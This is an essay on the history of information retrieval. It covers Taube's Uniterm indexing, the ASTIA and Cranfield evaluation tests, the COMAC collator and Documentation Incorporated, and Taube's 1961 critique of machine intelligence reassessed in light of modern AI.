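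In June 1953 ASTIA approved a fairer test, which would put the same questions to two indexes of the same documents. A literature search at the time suggested that nobody had done such a test before. The National Bureau of Standards' *Evaluation of Information Systems* (1967), a volume of abstracts, summarises Gull's 1956 account of it. Documentation Incorporated indexed 15,000 documents with an average of eight Uniterms each, while ASTIA's reference staff gave the same documents their usual subject headings. Each side then searched its own index for 98 requests that ASTIA had received in its normal work.

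Both sides found about 580 of the same reports. When they exchanged lists, ASTIA's staff accepted another 492 reports that only the company had found, and the company accepted 318 that only ASTIA had found. Both sides therefore considered 1,390 reports relevant, of which the company had found 77.1 per cent and ASTIA 64.6 per cent.

But the company rejected 1,089 of ASTIA's reports as irrelevant, and ASTIA rejected 488 of the company's, so the score depends on whose judgement of relevance is used. The last two rows below follow from Gull's counts if each side considered everything on its own list relevant.

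| Who judges relevance | Relevant reports | Found by ASTIA | Found by the company |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both sides must agree | 1,390 | 64.6% | 77.1% |
| ASTIA's staff | 2,479 | 80% | 43% |
| The company's staff | 1,878 | 48% | 83% |

Each side won easily by its own standard. Someone suggested sending both lists to the people who had made the requests, but nobody did. Cleverdon (1991) reports in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages* that the two groups were still arguing over the meaning of the first question at the end of their second day of meetings. Saracevic (2008) gives different totals for the test in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, but they do not add up. He also argues that the test's collapse taught later researchers never to rely on more than one judge of relevance for the same question.

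The mistakes on each side were easier to agree on. ASTIA's searchers had overlooked applicable headings, or had given up when a heading had too many cards. The company's staff had made errors in posting and comparing numbers, indexed inconsistently and failed to look up the right terms.

ASTIA went on assigning Uniterms to new reports alongside subject headings, hoping eventually to search them by machine. In 1959 it replaced both with a thesaurus. Barden, Hammond and Heald (1959), in *Automation of ASTIA*, explained that the Uniterms lacked definition, that nobody had kept an overall list of them, and that indexers had assigned them very inconsistently. The thesaurus had about 7,000 approved terms, drawn mainly from the old subject headings, with notes on their meaning and references between them. Some were phrases, such as "Radio frequency power". Searchers would still combine terms, so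 ASTIA kept coordinate indexing but gave up uncontrolled single words. Sanford and Theriault had moved in the same direction three years earlier.

### Cleverdon's test at Cranfield

In 1955 Cleverdon told a meeting of librarians in Detroit that the rival claims for indexing systems needed an independent test. An official of the US National Science Foundation was in the audience, and in 1957 the Foundation gave $28,000 for a two-year project at Cranfield. Cleverdon had no system to sell, although the simplicity of Uniterm had appealed to him from the start.

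He compared Uniterm with an alphabetical subject index, the Universal Decimal Classification, and a faceted classification, which builds up a subject from separate parts. Three indexers with different backgrounds indexed 18,000 aeronautical papers by all four systems. Half of the papers dealt with high-speed aerodynamics, so that he could see how the systems coped with a narrow field. Time limits for indexing ranged from two to sixteen minutes per paper.

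The ASTIA dispute shaped how Cleverdon scored the searches. In his plan for the project, *The Evaluation of Systems Used in Information Retrieval*, he wrote that nobody had suggested how to overcome such disagreements. He therefore had outside volunteers write questions based on particular papers in the collection. A search succeeded if it found the paper the question was based on, so nobody had to decide which other papers were relevant. He used 1,200 questions, with these results:

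| System | Searches that found the source paper |
|---|---:|
| Uniterm | 82% |
| Alphabetical subject index | 81.5% |
| Universal Decimal Classification | 75.6% |
| Faceted classification | 73.8% |

Cleverdon concluded that no system was significantly better than the others. He traced most failures to human error, and only about one in twenty to the indexing system. Giving the indexers more than four minutes per paper did not significantly improve the results. Uniterm's lead over the subject index is too small to matter, but the result counts against the view that indexing with single words must be much worse than careful cataloguing.

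It does not address the main complaints of the Atomic Energy Commission's librarians, which were about posting and false drops. Cleverdon deliberately left the mechanics of each index out of the comparison, since a library could improve them without changing the indexing. In *Aslib Cranfield research project* (1962), he analysed why searches missed the source papers but put off studying why they retrieved irrelevant ones.

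Researchers now separate these two kinds of failure. Recall is the share of a collection's relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. The main Cranfield test measured recall, but for only one document per question. In *The Cranfield tests*, Sparck Jones considers the test's real limitation to be that it did not measure precision.

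Contemporary critics mostly attacked the questions. Don Swanson of the University of Chicago pointed out in 1965 that many of them closely resembled the titles of their source papers. He estimated from a sample of 100 that matching the words of questions and titles would have found about 85 per cent of the papers, slightly more than any of the four systems did. John O'Connor had already warned that such questions might help some indexes more than others. Uniterm is an obvious candidate for such an advantage because its terms come from the authors' words.

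A related test shows that this way of scoring can change a ranking. Cleverdon's team compared Cranfield's faceted catalogue with an index of metallurgical literature at Western Reserve University. The Cranfield catalogue led by 90.3 per cent to 82.4 when the team counted only source papers, but Western Reserve led by 75.8 to 69.5 when they counted every paper judged at least partly relevant. Sparck Jones nevertheless thinks the original Cranfield conclusion was probably right, because indexing systems also tended to perform alike in many later tests that used other methods.

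### Taube's objection and the second Cranfield test

Taube went further than the other critics and objected to measuring relevance at all. In *A Note on the Pseudo-Mathematics of Relevance* (1965), he observed that writers on retrieval treated relevance as a matter of each user's opinion, then used the same word in equations and curves as if it were a quantity. He thought this was worse than careless ambiguity because it gave a doctrine undeserved mathematical authority. The argument resembles the one in his book on causation, where he had also looked for a single word with two meanings.

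Sparck Jones calls Taube's attack fundamentally mistaken because it confuses a judgement of relevance with the measure of precision. If a user judges four of ten documents relevant, the precision is 40 per cent, and the arithmetic is sound even though the judgements are personal. But Taube's objection does apply to anyone who treats that figure as a property of the index alone. In the ASTIA test, his company had seen how much a score could change depending on who judged relevance.

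In a second series of tests, Cleverdon tried to get better judgements of relevance instead of avoiding them. He asked researchers who had recently published papers to write down the questions behind their work. Students spent three months checking 1,400 documents against 279 questions for likely matches, and the researchers decided which of these were relevant. His team used these decisions to compare 29 ways of indexing the same collection.

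To Cleverdon's surprise, single words taken from the documents did better than almost every other method. They scored 65.0 on a measure of how well each method ranked relevant documents ahead of others. Merging different forms of a word raised the score to 65.8, and merging synonyms instead raised it to 65.2. The best set of terms from a controlled thesaurus scored 61.8, and uncontrolled phrases came last with 44.6.

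The searches retrieved many irrelevant documents. Looking for documents that shared at least one word with a question found 95 per cent of the relevant ones, but fewer than 1 per cent of the documents retrieved were relevant. Requiring four shared words raised that share to 7.6 per cent, but found only about 38 per cent of the relevant documents.

In *Aslib Cranfield Research Project* (1966), Cleverdon and Keen acknowledged that Taube had argued for single natural-language terms before they did. Their results support his choice of single words over the phrases and thesaurus terms that ASTIA and others adopted. But their indexers gave each document an average of 33 words, about four times as many as Documentation Incorporated had used in the ASTIA test, and worked in a laboratory where nobody had to keep a growing file up to date.

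## Documentation Incorporated, its machines and Taube's last years

Taube earned his living by keeping growing files up to date. He founded Documentation Incorporated in Washington with Gerald J. Sophar and, by later accounts, two other partners. Sources disagree about whether this was in 1951 or 1952. The company profile *Documentation Incorporated* (1998), whose compiler had spoken to Sophar by telephone in 1995, gives 1951. The biographical note *Mortimer Taube*, from the same online index, gives "1951-52?" in one place and 1952 in another. Taube and his staff were publishing on Uniterms by October 1952, so the company almost certainly existed by then, but no document from the time shows which year is correct.

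### What the company sold

Some customers paid the company to set up an index. Kilgour's *History of Library Computerization* (1970) mentions one that Taube and Gull installed in 1953 at General Electric's gas turbine division in Evendale, Ohio. Others, such as ASTIA, had the company do the indexing. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for theoretical work, including a 1957 report on how the size of a question relates to the work a retrieval system does to answer it.

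The profile lists projects that the company "conducted or proposed", without distinguishing between the two. One was to process 100,000 test reports for a national cancer chemotherapy centre. Others concerned screening chemical compounds, an electronic searching device called EDIAC, automatic dictionaries, and "nerve nets" (simplified models of networks of brain cells). The company also produced a printed catalogue for the Baltimore County Public Library. Most early computer-made catalogues in book form copied catalogue cards, but this one gave each heading once and listed the titles under it, as nineteenth-century catalogues had done.

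Its best-known customer was NASA. According to *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, another entry in the online index, Melvin Day of NASA hired the company to develop a centre for processing scientific information. Day had joined NASA in 1960 from the Atomic Energy Commission's information service, where Taube had also worked. The agency deliberated for months before deciding to use a contractor, so the contract cannot date from 1958, when NASA was founded. The work was under way by June 1963, when a government catalogue listed the company as the preparer of NASA's *Scientific and technical aerospace reports, cumulative indexes* (1963).

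The centre produced a journal of abstracts with a machine-made index, regular bibliographies, microfilm copies of reports, and magnetic copies of the index to NASA's whole collection. It also answered reference questions. Later accounts put the company's staff at well over 700, which is plausible given this work, but the figure seems to come from a newspaper obituary of Taube, and no payroll or contract confirms it.

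### The first computer searches

The earliest known computer searches of a library index used a Uniterm file, but Taube's company did not run them. Harley Tillitt of the US Naval Ordnance Test Station at China Lake, California, described the search system at an IBM seminar in May 1954. Kilgour traces the origins of library computing to this system and similar ones in engineering libraries. A Uniterm card held only a word and some numbers, so it was fairly easy to turn into a computer record.

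The Test Station used an IBM 701, a machine designed for calculation. It had no built-in way to represent letters, so the programmers wrote routines to simulate them. Its memory was unreliable, and on some 701s the average time between failures was under twenty minutes. Even so, the program could add documents, delete discarded ones, compare the lists for the terms in a question and print the document numbers they shared.

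Users were unhappy with the Test Station's system because the staff ran questions in batches, so answers came late, and each answer was just a list of document numbers to look up in another file. Use dwindled, and when an IBM 704 replaced the 701 in 1957, nobody rewrote the program for the 704. A couple of years later the staff rewrote it for a newer machine and had it print titles. General Electric's computer system at Evendale, which began in September 1958, printed authors, titles and abstracts from the start. Like the Test Station's, it could handle only "and" questions.

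The computer had made comparing numbers faster, but that was only one step in a search. A user who waited days for a list and then had to look up every number might have done better with the cards.

### How COMAC compared lists

Taube wanted a special machine for comparing lists, cheap enough for a busy library to own several. He set out the design in *The Comac*, a paper for an international conference in 1958. Comac stood for Continuous Multiple Access Collator. He imagined a collection of a million documents, each indexed under 20 terms from a vocabulary of 10,000, and worked out how long a two-term search would take with different punched-card machines.

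| Machine | What each card holds | Cards in the file | Time for a two-term search |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Luhn scanner | One document and its terms | 1,000,000 | About 16½ hours |
| Standard collator | One term and one document number | 20,000,000 | 10 to 20 minutes |
| COMAC | One term and up to 37 document numbers | 540,540 | 3 to 5 minutes |

The Luhn scanner, an experimental IBM device, read 1,000 cards a minute but had to read the whole file for every question. A collator, which offices used to merge two sorted decks of cards, needed only the decks for the two terms, about 2,000 cards each. But because it worked by moving cards, each card could carry only one document number, and a clerk had to put the matching cards back after every search.

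Taube proposed comparing document numbers without moving the cards they were on. The machine would read numbers from two cards and punch the matches on a third. A standard punched card has 80 columns of 12 positions. He set aside five columns for the term and the card's own number and kept one blank, which left 74 columns, or 37 pairs. Each pair has 24 positions, enough for a number of up to six digits at four positions per digit, so one card could hold 37 document numbers.

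The simpler of his two versions needed the numbers in ascending order. In the earlier example, the AIR list would read 12, 45, 78, 233 and the DUCTS list 45, 78, 190, 233. The search would go as follows:

1. The machine compares 12 with 45. They differ, and 12 is smaller, so it moves to the next number on the AIR list.
2. It compares 45 with 45, punches 45 on the result card and moves forward on both lists.
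3. It does the same with 78.
4. It compares 233 with 190 and moves forward on the DUCTS list, where 190 was the smaller number.
5. It compares 233 with 233 and punches the last match.

The result card now reads 45, 78, 233. The operator runs it against the ICING card, and the machine prints 45 and 233.

Every comparison moves the machine forward on at least one list, so two lists of 2,000 numbers need at most 3,999 comparisons, although they form four million possible pairs. Taube also sketched a version that would accept numbers in any order by comparing every number on one card with every number on the other. He doubted the extra circuitry would be worth the cost.

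The machine could also merge lists instead of finding what they shared. A librarian who wanted a card for ANTIBIOTICS could have it combine the lists for penicillin, streptomycin and aureomycin. This partly remedied the scattering of related words in a Uniterm index, though a person still had to know which words belonged together.

Most of the drop from 16½ hours in Taube's comparison comes from filing document numbers under terms, which Uniterm cards already did by hand. COMAC's main advantages over the standard collator were a file one thirty-seventh the size and no refiling. Taube also assumed lists of average length in calculating his times, but people often search for common words. A term that applied to one document in twenty would fill 1,352 cards, and at the reading speed he assumed, the machine would need between 45 minutes and just over an hour to read them.

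The finished machine was called the IBM 9900 Special Index Analyzer. According to the profile *Documentation Incorporated*, the company used it with an IBM 305 RAMAC, a magnetic-disk computer that printed the results. COMAC produced only document numbers, so the RAMAC presumably looked up each number on its disks, which gave direct access to any record, and printed the matching reference. This would have spared users the extra step that had annoyed them at the Test Station.

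The times in the table are estimates from before the machine was built. Taube reported on experiments with it to the Air Force in April 1961 and published them the next year, with a discussion of "an improved Comac" based on those experiments. The publication's title does not specify the improvements.

The company later replaced the RAMAC with an IBM 1401, a general business computer. Taube had argued that a machine's design should follow from its special purpose, but general computers soon became fast enough that this mattered less. The medical index MEDLARS, which began operating in 1964, stored the terms under each citation, as the Luhn scanner's cards did. Taube had considered that arrangement hopeless for a large undivided collection.

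### *Computers and Common Sense*

In the year of the COMAC experiments, Taube published a short book, *Computers and Common Sense*. Taube (1961) found very little evidence that machines could translate, learn as people do, make decisions, or carry out any other intelligent task that a person can.

Taube's main argument was that people can mechanise a task only if they can first formalise it, that is, write it out completely as rules, because a computer works by rules. He held that nobody had done this for language or learning and that nobody was likely to. Jahoda (1962), in *Machine Translation*, a review for college librarians, drew out the implication that machines could not write abstracts or index documents either.

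Taube thought machine translation required both languages to break down into formal elements, with each element of one corresponding to exactly one element of the other. He denied that either condition held. The second is easy to doubt, since the English "know" covers both *savoir* and *connaître* in French, and a translator has to choose from the context.

Taube distinguished learning the rules of chess from learning to play it. The rules can be formalised, but he estimated that this would take 10¹²⁰ instructions for a forty-move game. The mathematician Claude Shannon had reached the same number in 1950 by allowing about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, one by each player, over forty such pairs: (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰. No computer can therefore play by listing every possible game. But Shannon had already proposed that a program look a few moves ahead and estimate which position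 is better, so the number does not prove that computers cannot play well.

These arguments rested on a theory of meaning. Bardi (2024), in *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*, quotes Taube's example of the sentence "this stone is grey". Taube thought that understanding it also requires some sense of what the stone is not, and that this background has no sharp boundary. Logicians leave the background out, which is reasonable unless they treat what remains as the whole of meaning. He wrote that experience is "primarily aesthetic, an affair of feeling and not logic".

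Bardi places Taube in analytic philosophy, the tradition of Quine and Tarski, whom he discusses in the book. But the passage on the stone is full of Whitehead's technical terms, such as "prehension" and "actual entities". These terms are much better evidence of Whitehead's influence than the chapter title in Taube's first book.

### The General Problem Solver and public money

One program Taube criticized was the General Problem Solver, by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. It compared the present state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. Newell and Simon presented the program as a simulation of human thought. According to Bardi, Taube objected that such rules worked in controlled settings but had little to do with how people use context to solve problems.

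The criticism of the word "general" was justified. For each kind of problem, a person had to give the program the possible operations and the differences they would reduce, which was a good part of the work. But Newell and Simon had some evidence for their claim about human thought. They had compared the program's steps with what a student said while solving logic problems, and found similarities. The evidence covered one sort of puzzle, and Taube could fairly reply that most thinking is not like it.

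He also feared that exaggerated promises would divert public money from more pressing needs. He thought researchers were treating the possibility of thinking machines as a reason to believe in them. He wrote that when scientists accept explanations merely because nothing rules them out, "science becomes indistinguishable from superstition". In an addendum on "scientific aberrations", he recalled alchemy and phrenology and warned that academic respectability does not prove an enterprise sound.

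Taube was not a neutral judge of federal spending, since the Air Force was paying for his own research. His company's projects also included nerve nets and automatic dictionaries. But official opinion on machine translation soon moved closer to his. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding for it fell sharply.

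Jahoda found the book interesting and often amusing, but its tone made him doubt Taube's detachment, which he considered essential in a critic. Taube had admitted in his introduction that the argument was sometimes devious, explaining that "if the fox twists and turns, so must the hound." Jahoda also noticed that the book would reassure librarians who feared for their jobs. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was more sympathetic and agreed with Taube that science needed critics as literature and the arts did.

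Taube could build searching machines and hold these views because COMAC did nothing he thought impossible. It tested whether two numbers were the same, a completely formal task. An indexer had already decided that a report was about icing, and a searcher would decide whether it was useful. Four years later, he objected to measuring relevance out of the same wish to keep human judgement apart from arithmetic.

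### The book after sixty-five years

Taube's claims about what computers could not do have turned out to be wrong. Computers now translate between many languages, write abstracts and index documents. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules of chess. The program learned by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Taube had thought that no machine could get from knowing the rules to knowing how to play.

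Taube's argument fails because nobody had to write out the rules of translation. Programmers wrote a procedure for learning, and the system adjusted millions of numbers until its output resembled examples of good translation. If the trained system counts as a set of rules because it runs on a computer, then translation can be formalised, and Taube was wrong to deny it. If it does not count as a formalisation, he was wrong that a task must be formalised before a machine can do it. He had a point about the methods of 1961, because rules written by hand never produced good general translation.

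His claims about evidence do not depend on any of this. In 1961 nobody had shown a machine that could translate well or solve problems in general, and a promise to build one was not a result. But Taube also concluded that no machine could ever do these things, and that claim needed evidence of its own. Bardi compares him to Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. By that standard Taube's prediction was respectable because it could be tested, although it turned out to be wrong.

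Taube's theory of meaning is harder to judge. Language models represent words as positions in a continuous space, where meanings can shade into one another much as he described. These positions are numerical, though, and he thought that numbers could not capture meaning. The models' success shows that machines can translate, but not whether they have anything like the felt background in his example of the stone. Taube would probably have said that they do not, but he had also expected this lack to prevent them from translating.

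Recent scholars have found merit in the book, though it now has little value as a forecast of what machines would do. Garvey (2021), in *The "General Problem Solver" Does Not Exist*, concludes that much of the criticism remains relevant despite technical changes in AI, and values Taube for criticising the field on behalf of the public. Bardi extends the warning about overpromising to quantum computing and genetic engineering, and cites Vieira and Karpinski (2024), who credit Taube with foreseeing the limits of a purely mechanistic approach to intelligence. These judgements are most convincing on how researchers win money and authority.

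### Taube's death and the sale of the company

Taube died on 3 September 1965 in Annapolis, Maryland, according to later accounts after sailing his boat. He had been writing another book on philosophy. The Special Libraries Association had given him its first award for distinguished contributions to special librarianship in 1952, and the American Documentation Institute gave him its Award of Merit posthumously in 1966. His friend Maurice Tauber called his contributions "landmarks in the growth of information science".

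The company kept its NASA work for a time. In May 1966 it was running the agency's information facility from College Park, Maryland. *Improving Announcement Media for Technical Reports* (Price, 1966) described experiments there in preparing abstract journals and their indexes for the printer. Taube had worked on the same problem with scissors, card and a camera for the *Technical Information Pilot*.

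Leasco, a computer-leasing firm, later bought Documentation Incorporated. The company profile adds, with a question mark, that a corporation called Alliance then bought Leasco. This is probably a confused memory of Reliance, an insurance company that Leasco took over in 1968 and whose name it later adopted.
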